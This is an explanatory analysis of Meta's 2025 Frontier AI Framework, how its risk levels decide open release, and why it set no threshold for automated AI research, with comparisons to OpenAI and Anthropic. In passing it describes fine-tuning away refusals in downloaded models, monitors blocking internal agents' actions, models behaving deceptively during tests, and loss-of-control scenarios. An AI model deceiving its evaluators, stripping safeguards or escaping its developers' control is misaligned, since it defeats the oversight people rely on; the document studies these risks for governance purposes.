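# Meta's Frontier AI Framework, automated AI research and the 2025 retreat from open release

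## Background on open weights and automated AI research

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for its most advanced AI models, on 3 February 2025. The framework listed the large-scale harms Meta meant to prevent, all involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and the thresholds at which Meta would withhold a model or stop developing it. It set no such threshold for models that can do the work of AI researchers. Meta was then the best-known American developer to let anyone download its leading models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a second version that includes a test of AI research ability, and it kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed.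 Between August and October 2026 it began publishing models for download again.

How much the missing threshold mattered depends on what a company gives up when it releases a model's weights and on what could happen if a model does AI research.

### What publishing a model's weights changes

A large AI model is, in practical terms, a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Anyone with the file and enough hardware to load it can run the model.

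Most leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers. Customers send requests to those servers, so the developer can screen requests, close accounts, correct faults or take the model offline. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further. Meta usually calls this "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because the download normally leaves out the training data needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

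Publication is also permanent. The developer can delete its download page, but copies that others have already downloaded keep working, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A chat model refuses to help with a nerve agent because its developer trained it on examples of refusal, and the effect of that training is stored in the same file as everything else the model learned. A person with the file can remove the refusals by training the model a little more on examples of compliance, for a small fraction of the original training cost. Many developers also use separate programs to filter requests and answers, but someone running a downloaded model can leave these out.

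Once a model's weights are released, its developer also cannot monitor the copies that run on other people's machines. Monitoring can be extensive while the developer still runs the model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026, an automatic monitor checked every action of Anthropic's internal research agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) before the action took effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

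Meta made this trade-off knowingly, arguing in its framework that sharing weights shows outsiders how a model works and lets the wider community assess its capabilities independently, which improves Meta's own evaluation of risk (Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg had already made a broader case for open source. The argument about testing has some merit, because a researcher can examine a model far more closely with the weights than through a chat window. But most of that outside scrutiny comes after release, when an alarming result can no longer change who has the model.

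Meta's open-weight models were called Llama. Meta offered the first one to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta released the weights for commercial use under its own licence. Llama was still Meta's open-weight line when the company wrote the 2025 framework.

### How much AI research AI systems now do

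AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as writing training code, launching and monitoring experiments, interpreting the results and, in its most advanced form, deciding what to try next. Mint describes a scale of automation from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where a system finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

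OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update dated 18 November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

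These are success rates on tasks that staff delegated to AI, not the share of all research that AI performs, and OpenAI measured them itself. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

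Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, in the AL4 sense, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI's work carries its own risk of error.

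METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the assessment on trust.

### Why developers treat it as a danger

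Faster research would have some benefits. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argues for it on the grounds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but says this does not make rapid self-improvement an outcome worth pursuing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists the full automation of AI research among the extreme risks because it could shorten the time available for dealing with other risks and outpace the institutions meant to govern them. The Forum is an industry body that includes Meta. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the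 acceleration to AI. At that rate, a three-month round of safety testing spans nearly six months of progress at the old pace, so its results go out of date sooner.

AI-assisted research can also create a feedback loop, in which a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner or works better, and it then gives more help with the next model. Researchers call the full version recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what else limits research, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes to run. OpenAI said in its September post that such bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress behind the growth in agents' output. METR was less reassuring. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's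 view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but the pace could by default accelerate further. Control is also a concern, because people may understand AI systems less well if AI does more of the work of building them.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

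The last concern is that the ability to automate AI research will spread. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly as commercial secrecy and partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, if a written description of the methods would help competitors enough to be worth withholding, a model that can do the research would help them more.

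### Internal use, theft and release

A model with this ability can have significant effects even if its developer never releases it. The Indian Express reported that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. Rules that apply only when a company is about to release a model would come too late for this internal use. The developer has to test for the ability during training, or at least before using the model to help develop the next one.

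Someone who steals a model's weights gains its research ability without paying for the training, and can ignore any limits the developer had set for itself. Developers respond by restricting which employees can access the weights and by securing their systems against intruders.

Deliberately releasing a model's weights has the same effect as theft, except that everyone can get a copy. A company may spend heavily on protecting the weights from spies, but that protection no longer serves a purpose once it posts them for download. Security still matters before release and for any stronger model the company holds back. A developer that releases its weights therefore has to get the decision right the first time, because neither security nor monitoring can make up for a mistake.

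Some people who downloaded such a model could do little with it, because running it would be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. List prices probably overstate the cost of the computing, but AI experiments need additional chips. Well-funded laboratories and governments would probably be the first to benefit from an openly released AI researcher, and they are also best placed to start their own feedback loop.

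### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones and METR wrote a primer on the idea. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual structure as "if-then", with two kinds of threshold applied in sequence. A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it could contribute to extreme harm if released without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and uses a second threshold, which the Forum calls an acceptable training or deployment threshold, to decide whether it can safely continue.

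A developer's assessment of a model's risk depends heavily on what it compares the model with. It can use a fixed standard from a past date, or it can ask how much the model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. The fixed standard is clear, but it can put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less careful. The comparison with existing models and tools adapts to circumstances, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little risk to the one before while the total keeps rising.

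Meta agreed to write a framework when it signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories also included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

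The signatories promised strong protection against theft for "unreleased" model weights, which leaves companies free to publish theirs. The text is even looser about risks. It doesn't list the ones a framework must cover, so a company could leave out AI research automation and still technically comply. Meta published its framework a week before the French summit opened.

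## How the February 2025 framework decides whether a model is released

Under the Seoul commitments, Meta had to say when a risk becomes intolerable, but it could choose its own threshold. Many developers use capability thresholds, which trigger stricter rules once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), these are the most common thresholds for biological risks, partly because developers can measure a capability more easily than a risk.

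Meta first named the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, then described how someone might use a model to cause them, and then asked how much a given model would help. It gave two main reasons for starting with harms. Abilities change as the technology develops, whereas the harms people want to avoid stay much the same, so thresholds tied to harms should last longer. People can also use the same ability for good or bad ends, so a rule based only on ability would hold back models that endanger nobody.

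The point that the same ability can serve good or bad ends is fair, since a model with a graduate's knowledge of chemistry helps far more students than people planning a poisoning. But Meta can't observe a catastrophe in advance, so it still has to test a model's abilities and infer the harm from them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, lists Meta among the nine with capability thresholds.

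The framework applies only to Meta's most advanced models, which it defines in two slightly different ways. The introduction covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, while the appendix covers only models that exceed them. The first definition would therefore include a new Llama that only matched the best model on the market, but the second would not.

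### Outcomes, scenarios and abilities

Meta calls an outcome catastrophic if it would do large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm that could plausibly result directly from access to an advanced model. The framework lists six such outcomes. Each had to meet four criteria, including that existing tools could not already bring it about.

Three of them are cyberattacks and fraud:

- AI breaks into a company's well-defended network, with no human help from the first intrusion to the theft or ransom at the end.
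- AI finds serious, previously unknown flaws in popular and well-secured software, and exploits them before defenders can find and fix them.
- AI runs long, elaborate frauds, such as those in which a scammer befriends the victim over weeks, on a scale that does widespread economic damage.

The other three involve chemical and biological weapons:

- People with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
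- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons, comparable to agents that already exist.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

When Meta replaced the framework in 2026, it added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

Each outcome has at least one threat scenario, a more specific account of who does what with the model. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a short analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the bar for the cyber outcomes "very high". In the scenario about software flaws, the AI has to find and exploit weaknesses that would take a team of human experts a month or more on average, and do so quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market. The biological scenarios require less automation. The one about weapons with new properties requires only that a well-resourced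 group could "meaningfully accelerate" its work.

Meta's experts derive enabling capabilities from each scenario, which are the abilities a model would need for the scenario to succeed. Examples include performing like a professional in difficult hacking contests and explaining technical science to people without training. Meta published only examples and withheld the full steps of each scenario, saying it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency against security. That caution makes sense for weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Meta's tests match the dangers they are supposed to detect.

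### From a planned model to a test result

The process begins before training, when Meta compares the model it plans to build with its own earlier models and other companies' models by expected abilities, intended uses, likely benefits and the computing power required. The most similar models become a "reference class", which staff use during training to judge whether the new model is developing as expected. If Meta expects the new model to go well beyond any existing one, experts first hold an exercise to look for new kinds of risk.

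Meta starts testing on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The first tests check whether the model lacks the enabling capabilities. If it falls short on them, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring it. If it performs well enough on all the capabilities a scenario needs, Meta investigates whether the model would enable the scenario itself.

Meta may also run uplift studies to tell a moderate risk from a high one. In these experiments, one group of people attempts a task with the model, while a control group attempts it with only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and other AI models. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

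The tests depend partly on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta distinguishes between closed deployment within the company or in its own products, limited release to trusted outside partners, and full release for open research and development. Testers are meant to give the model the software tools that a particular attacker might add. They may also consider the attacker's budget and access to computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. Meta acknowledges that a model might behave deceptively during testing, which would make the results unreliable.

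### The three risk levels

Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels. Each carries a short instruction, a rule about security and a set of measures.

| Level and instruction | Standard | Security rule | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: stop development | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Pause, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe; if there are none, develop no further without adequate mitigations |
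| High: do not release | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and theft | Reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate: release | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release strategy | Mitigations depend on test results and the release strategy |

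A model provides uplift if it helps with parts of an attack, and it enables a scenario if it makes the whole scenario possible. A model that wrote persuasive messages in forty languages might give a fraud gang significant uplift. To enable Meta's fraud scenario, a model would have to run the entire scheme, from befriending the victims to moving their money, for much less than the black-market price.

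The main text of Meta's framework rules out releasing a high-risk model "externally". The security rule also keeps such a model out of Meta's own products, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, because only a core research team can have access to it. The ban on external release might not do this by itself, since Meta counts use in its own products as closed deployment.

### How demanding "uniquely enable" is

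Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model reaches the critical standard only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.

Suppose another company already offers a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, and Meta then trains one that is just as good. Meta's model does not uniquely enable such an attack, because an attacker who could not get it would use the other company's.

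The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, written the week the document came out, raises this case and one in which a small group of human experts could design a bioweapon themselves. The Center, which argues for binding safety evaluations in the United States, found Meta's wording unclear on both. Read literally, the definition in Meta's appendix means that in either case Meta's model is not essential if something else would do the job.

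The second network-breaking model is harder to classify. It isn't critical, because it isn't unique. It doesn't fit the high level either, because Meta reserves that level for models that give significant uplift but do not enable any scenario, and this one does. The outcome would probably depend on uplift. As *Meta Frontier AI Framework* points out, Meta measures uplift against a baseline that includes existing AI models, so a company could deploy a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available. A control group with the rival model would do about as well as the group with Meta's. That result would make the risk moderate, and the framework's instruction for moderate risk is to release the model.

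The result of an uplift study depends heavily on how the control group can use the rival model. If that model is closed, its developer's controls may keep an attacker from using its full ability, so a downloadable copy of Meta's model would give real uplift. Meta's definition of an uplift study refers only to "existing AI models" and does not specify how the control group accesses them. Without that detail, the baseline is open to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

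The word "uniquely" also weakens one of Meta's own arguments. Meta explains that each threat scenario describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. It concludes that if a model does not uniquely enable that part, nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe, because the part remains a barrier. This follows if the model can't do the part at all, but not if both the model and a rival can, because the part is then no longer a barrier.

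The Center also objected that a model must have all of a scenario's enabling capabilities before it crosses a threshold, so a model that helps with a single important step escapes some of the safeguards. This describes the critical level well. It is less fair to the high level, where Meta's standard is whether the model significantly improves performance on "key capabilities or tasks", so help with one crucial step could be enough.

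### How a critical model can avoid a halt

As Meta's table is worded, a model that uniquely enables a scenario still doesn't reach the critical level if Meta can mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". *Meta Frontier AI Framework* argues that this makes the requirement to stop development easy to avoid. Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or point to safeguards so strict that they would make the model safe but much less useful.

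Judging a model by how people will be able to use it is somewhat reasonable, but it means the halt would rarely apply. Meta could keep training a model too dangerous to publish if it planned to use the model only internally. The protection from keeping it internal would last only until Meta changed its plan or someone stole the weights.

A model that reaches the critical level can still be reclassified. Development pauses while experts look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. They might find, for example, that a group could complete the scenario with the model's help but would still fail at a later stage of the attack. Meta then adds that stage to the framework as a new scenario and runs its assessments again. If the model's help isn't enough to complete the new scenario, Meta can lower the model's risk level to high and resume development. If the experts find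 no further barrier, Meta keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has adequate ones.

This is logically defensible, because a catastrophe that still faces a real obstacle is less likely than one that faces none, and the move to high does not permit release either. But the timing is troubling. Meta would be revising its threshold after a model had reached it, when the company had already paid for most of the training and had a strong incentive to find another barrier. Meta said it involves outside specialists in threat modelling where relevant or required, but it did not require an outsider to agree that the new barrier was real.

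### Where judgement replaces measurement

Meta set no fixed list of tests for its models. It said the science of evaluation was too immature for one, and that staff would choose tests based on the model's abilities and the latest research. In two footnotes, Meta also acknowledged that it had no numerical thresholds for sufficient performance on the enabling capabilities or for significant uplift. Experts judge both from the evidence, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

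Once Meta has applied its mitigations to a model, the research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines if needed. A "leadership team" then asks for more testing or information, requires more mitigations or improvements, or approves the release. Meta did not say who is on this team. The framework does not list outright refusal among these options, although its instruction for high-risk models implies that refusal is possible.

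In its comparison, METR found eight of the nine elements it looked for in Meta's framework, including conditions for halting deployment and development. The missing element is a timetable for evaluations. Meta committed to testing a first checkpoint and said that it "typically" repeats the tests near the end of training, but it set no interval between them. METR recorded whether each element was present, so inclusion does not mean that a commitment is strict or easy to verify.

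Meta's admissions are honest, and a made-up number would not have been better. Still, two careful panels could assign the same model different risk levels based on the same results, and nobody outside the company could tell which was right. Meta said it might re-evaluate some models when it revised the framework, but that would be too late for models already released openly.

For any model below the critical level, Meta considers benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release it. Meta admits that it can't measure the benefits well. Open access to a model plainly helps scientists, for instance, but Meta saw no reliable way to put a value on the resulting research. It also offers no rule for weighing a benefit against a risk. The instruction not to release a high-risk model leaves little room for such weighing, so benefits probably matter most when Meta chooses mitigations,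 or when experts are unsure whether an uplift is significant. In the second case, a general belief in the value of open models could influence the decision.

### The intention to keep releasing models

In the framework, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly, in line with the processes it set out there. The accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), was more emphatic, describing open sourcing AI as "not optional" and essential to America's position in technology, economic growth and national security.

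Several of the mitigations Meta listed would do little to make an open release safer. They include further training, filters against misuse, checks against sanctions lists, blocks on particular countries and release in stages. Anyone who has the weights could undo the training and run the model without the filters. Sanctions checks and country blocks can control who downloads from Meta but not who receives a copy afterwards. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but only until the weights are public. Meta listed better monitoring of open models after release as a subject that needed more research.

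A full release therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment of the model's underlying abilities. If that assessment rates the risk as high, Meta has few ways to reduce it to moderate and still publish the weights. It could keep the model closed, the option that drew the press's attention.

### How the press read the document

TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the new limits with Zuckerberg's well-publicised wish to make artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) available to everyone. CDO Magazine's *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) drew the same contrast eleven days after publication. The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" after the company's long publicity campaign for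 open source, but noted that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set such limits.

Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* suggested that Meta was probably responding to the surge of open AI tools, particularly those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had attracted much attention in the preceding weeks. DeepSeek may have influenced the announcement's talk of a race, but the deadline Meta had accepted in Seoul better explains the timing.

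Some reports simplified the framework's risk levels. CDO Magazine described high-risk systems as ones that might make an attack easier without making it fully reliable, but left out whether the attack could happen without Meta's model. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* reproduced the framework's "uniquely enable" standard but did not examine what the phrase would exclude.

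9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have ‘catastrophic outcomes’* focused on the security rule for critical models, under which Meta promises protection only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It took this as an admission that Meta might fail to contain such a model. No company can guarantee that it will keep a determined state out of its systems, so the reference to technical limits is unremarkable. "Commercially practicable" is more worrying, because it allows cost to limit how well Meta protects the models it considers most dangerous. The rule for high-risk models, one level down, has no such qualification.

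## Why the 2025 framework had no threshold for AI research

The 2025 framework mentions automated AI research once, in section 4.2, on testing. Testers try to prepare a model as an attacker might, and Meta wrote that they also account for "enabling capabilities, such as automated AI R&D" (research and development), because these could make the model's other abilities easier to enhance. AI research is not one of the six catastrophic outcomes and appears in none of the published threat scenarios. No level of research ability triggers a rule on security, development or release.

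METR classes this as a form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during tests. Of the twelve companies in its comparison, only Meta handled the subject this way. Suppose a criminal gang downloads a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at AI research. The gang could have it write practice problems in hacking, train a copy of itself on them, test the copy and repeat. The gang might end up with a model much better at hacking than the one Meta tested, so testers have good reason to allow for that possibility. But under this approach, research ability matters only if it makes an attack or a weapon more likely.

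### Four criteria an outcome had to meet

Meta gave no specific reason for leaving AI research off its list of outcomes. The likeliest reasons lie in its four criteria, all of which an outcome had to meet:

- The outcome is plausible, meaning that Meta can identify a causal path to it and define at least one threat scenario on that path that testers can simulate.
- It is catastrophic, with harm that is large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
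- It is net new, so that nobody can already bring it about with existing tools at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or for the same cost.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel the harm at once, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

These criteria apply to outcomes, but automating AI research is an ability, so anyone arguing for its inclusion has to name a harm it could cause. One candidate is loss of control, in which a company's automated researchers build successors that people can no longer direct or shut down. Another is proliferation, in which a hostile group uses a published model to develop a far more dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum worries that AI progress could outpace the institutions meant to govern it, but this is harder to express as an outcome because nothing devastating happens at the moment progress speeds up.

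Loss of control would be catastrophic. Proliferation could be too, but the final harm would probably be a cyberattack or a weapon, which Meta had already listed. Meta also defined catastrophic outcomes as possible direct results of access to an advanced model. The damage from either loss of control or proliferation would come from a later model that nobody had trained yet, so it is debatable whether it counts as direct.

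The "net new" criterion is the easiest to satisfy. In February 2025 nobody could buy AI that could do a research team's work. A large company could speed up its work by hiring, but Meta's wording covers who does something and at what cost, and a small group could not have hired a hundred AI researchers.

The plausibility criterion is harder to meet because it requires a scenario that testers can simulate. Testers can give a model research tasks and score the results. METR points to two public benchmarks, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, that measure how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. But nobody can test a successor that is still three generations away, or observe whether people would keep control of it.

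Meta did not ask for a simulation of the whole path in its other domains, though. Each scenario covers only an essential part of the path, and testing a biological scenario does not involve releasing a pathogen. One biological scenario only requires that a group with extensive resources "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a new biological agent. A similar scenario for AI research would have a well-funded group use the model to meaningfully accelerate its development of a more dangerous AI system. Testers could measure this in an uplift study by giving two teams of engineers the same chips and deadline, but only one team the model. The study would be expensive and its result rough, but the same is true of uplift studies in biology.

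Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to the plausibility criterion itself. They accept that failing to find a causal path is some evidence that none exists, but they criticize Meta for excluding every danger its staff cannot spell out in advance. This is a serious problem for loss of control, since part of the worry is that a very capable system would find routes its makers had not thought of. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has identified. Such an estimate would at least make a company's assumptions visible, although it is hard to see how anyone would check it.

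The last criterion, that an outcome be instantaneous or irremediable, looks like the most natural reason to leave AI research out, but this argument is weakest for a company that intends to publish its weights. Faster research would do any damage over months or years, and people could in principle stop at any point. Slow harm still meets the criterion if people can't remedy it, and whether they can depends partly on who has the model. A company that keeps its weights can switch off its automated researchers if it notices trouble and is willing to fall behind, but nobody can switch off every copy of an openly released model.

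### How OpenAI used nearly the same criteria

Ten weeks after Meta published its framework, OpenAI updated its own and reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely, and a footnote credits Meta's framework as a partial source. The "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" criteria are worded almost identically in both frameworks. OpenAI split Meta's plausibility criterion into plausibility, which requires a causal path to severe harm, and measurability, which requires tests that can closely track the potential for that harm.

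Under these criteria, OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of its three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It called the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", and described it as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. OpenAI particularly feared that new risks would emerge faster than it could identify and reduce them through oversight, including risks to human control of the AI system itself.

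Two differences probably explain the result. OpenAI asks whether a capability creates a risk of severe harm, so it can list a capability even if the harm could take several forms. It also needs only a test that tracks the danger, not a scenario that testers can act out. Measuring how much research a model can do is much more practical than simulating how people might lose control of its successors.

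OpenAI's criteria also excluded some risks. The company moved autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires the resources to keep running, to a group of "research categories" because it considered its understanding of the threat too immature. So Meta was not unusual in wanting to understand a risk before writing a rule about it. But OpenAI published a list of the risks it had set aside, with a planned response to each, and Meta had no equivalent in 2025. In its 2026 framework, Meta did identify outcomes that "warrant investigation now", although nobody could yet measure them rigorously.

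### Meta's reasons for a short list

Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes, which it thought were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" from abilities its models might never have. In February 2025 it was reasonable to see AI research automation as one of those theoretical risks. Even in March 2026, by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents failed at most of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. A safety team has limited staff, and designing tests of AI research leaves them less time to find out whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen.

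Meta also wanted to base its decisions on evidence, and it noted that experts disagreed considerably about how and when AI capabilities would develop. If a company sets a threshold before anyone knows what to measure, the threshold may be so vague that the company can always claim not to have reached it, or so low that it holds back harmless models.

OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement illustrates this problem. A model can reach it by causing a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would therefore learn that it had crossed the line only after months of acceleration. The other way to reach the threshold, meant to give earlier warning, is for the model to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain how this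 would differ from the narrow superhuman performance AI systems already show.

Openness gave Meta another reason for caution about new thresholds. Open models are useful to universities and start-ups largely because they have the skills of an AI researcher, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting data. Meta's objection to rules based on ability alone applies particularly well here, because nearly everyone who uses these skills will do so harmlessly. A defender of Meta could add that if only closed models can do AI research, the few companies that own them will gain most of the benefit.

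These are good arguments for making AI research a lower priority in early 2025, but weaker ones for having no threshold at all, because a company that postpones work on a distant danger needs some way to know when it is no longer distant. Meta did have a process for this. It promised periodic workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes, as well as its exercise before training an unusually advanced model, and it wrote that new outcomes might come from "entirely novel risk domains". Meta could have added AI research to the framework through any of these reviews.

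But the reviewers would presumably have applied the same four criteria. Meta wanted evidence before it made a rule, but until it made one, the framework did not require anyone to measure research ability.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose that Meta, under the 2025 rules, trains a model that can do several days of AI research unaided. Given a question, it writes the code, runs the experiments, fixes what breaks and reports a result that a skilled researcher would accept. OpenAI claimed slightly less for its own system in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), that system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

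Meta expects a model it is about to train to go well beyond existing ones, so its experts hold an exercise to look for new risks. They discuss automated AI research but cannot agree on a scenario that testers could simulate, and they leave the list of outcomes unchanged.

Meta then begins testing an early checkpoint. The model has a fair amount of biology knowledge and writes excellent code, so Meta runs uplift studies in both the weapons and cyber domains. In each study, the people with Meta's model do about as well as the control group. The testers also consider whether an attacker could use the model's research skills to make it better at hacking, but decide that the attackers in their scenarios could not afford enough chips.

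The experts therefore find that the model provides no significant uplift towards any threat scenario and rate it a moderate risk, the level at which Meta's framework calls for release.

Everyone in this example has followed the rules and read the results correctly, yet Meta would be giving a model capable of doing AI research well to anyone with the hardware to run it. An organisation with plenty of chips and few experts would gain the most. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research staff were already getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of human labour. A rival company or a government could use Meta's model in the same way, then use whatever it built to speed up the next round of research, and Meta could not see or stop this.

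Meta could still decide to keep the model closed. It described the framework as one part of a wider system of AI governance that also covers other risks, and its leadership team has to approve any release. But keeping the model closed would be at Meta's discretion, since it had made no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

### Whether the cyber tests would catch it anyway

A model that does AI research has to program well, and good programmers can often find security flaws. Meta wrote that it would "typically" test a model for cybersecurity risks once the model reached a sufficient standard of coding, and it had developed a public evaluation, CyberSecEval, for the purpose. One could therefore object that the example is unrealistic, because any model this good at research would also be dangerously good at hacking, and the cyber rules would prevent its release.

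There is some support for this. Collman and his co-authors argue that models' abilities tend to rise together because models reason in a general way. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. In September 2026, the same month it announced its research system, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the highest threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A Meta model with similar abilities would have faced a serious cyber assessment under the 2025 framework, and if it had been the first of its kind, the assessment would probably have stopped an open release.

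The protection is much weaker for a model released after a comparable rival, because Meta measures uplift against a baseline that includes rival models. The later model's cyber risk can then drop to moderate even though its research ability is no lower. Publishing its weights would also give that ability to people who could not get it from the rival's closed model.

Meta could also reduce the cyber risk separately, for example by leaving material about hacking out of the training data. A model made worse at hacking could still be very good at designing experiments and training other models. Collman and his co-authors raise a similar problem with Google DeepMind's framework, where mitigations for the dangerous abilities it lists may not extend to those it omits.

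The skills also overlap only in part. AI research requires judgement about which experiment to run and whether a result is real, while an attack on a company's network requires stealth and knowledge of its defences. Meta's cyber scenarios are demanding, and a model might do days of useful research well before it could break into a well-defended network from start to finish. So the cyber tests would flag a model with strong research ability only if it also posed a new and severe cyber risk.

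### Internal use and stolen weights

The example so far assumes that Meta wants to publish the model. If Meta kept it for its own researchers, the framework would limit it even less. The introduction covers catastrophes that result directly from a model's "development or release", so harm from internal work is within its scope. But the threat scenarios describe how "threat actors" might use a model to do damage, which doesn't fit cases without an attacker, such as a company automating its own research too quickly or a model escaping its developers' control.

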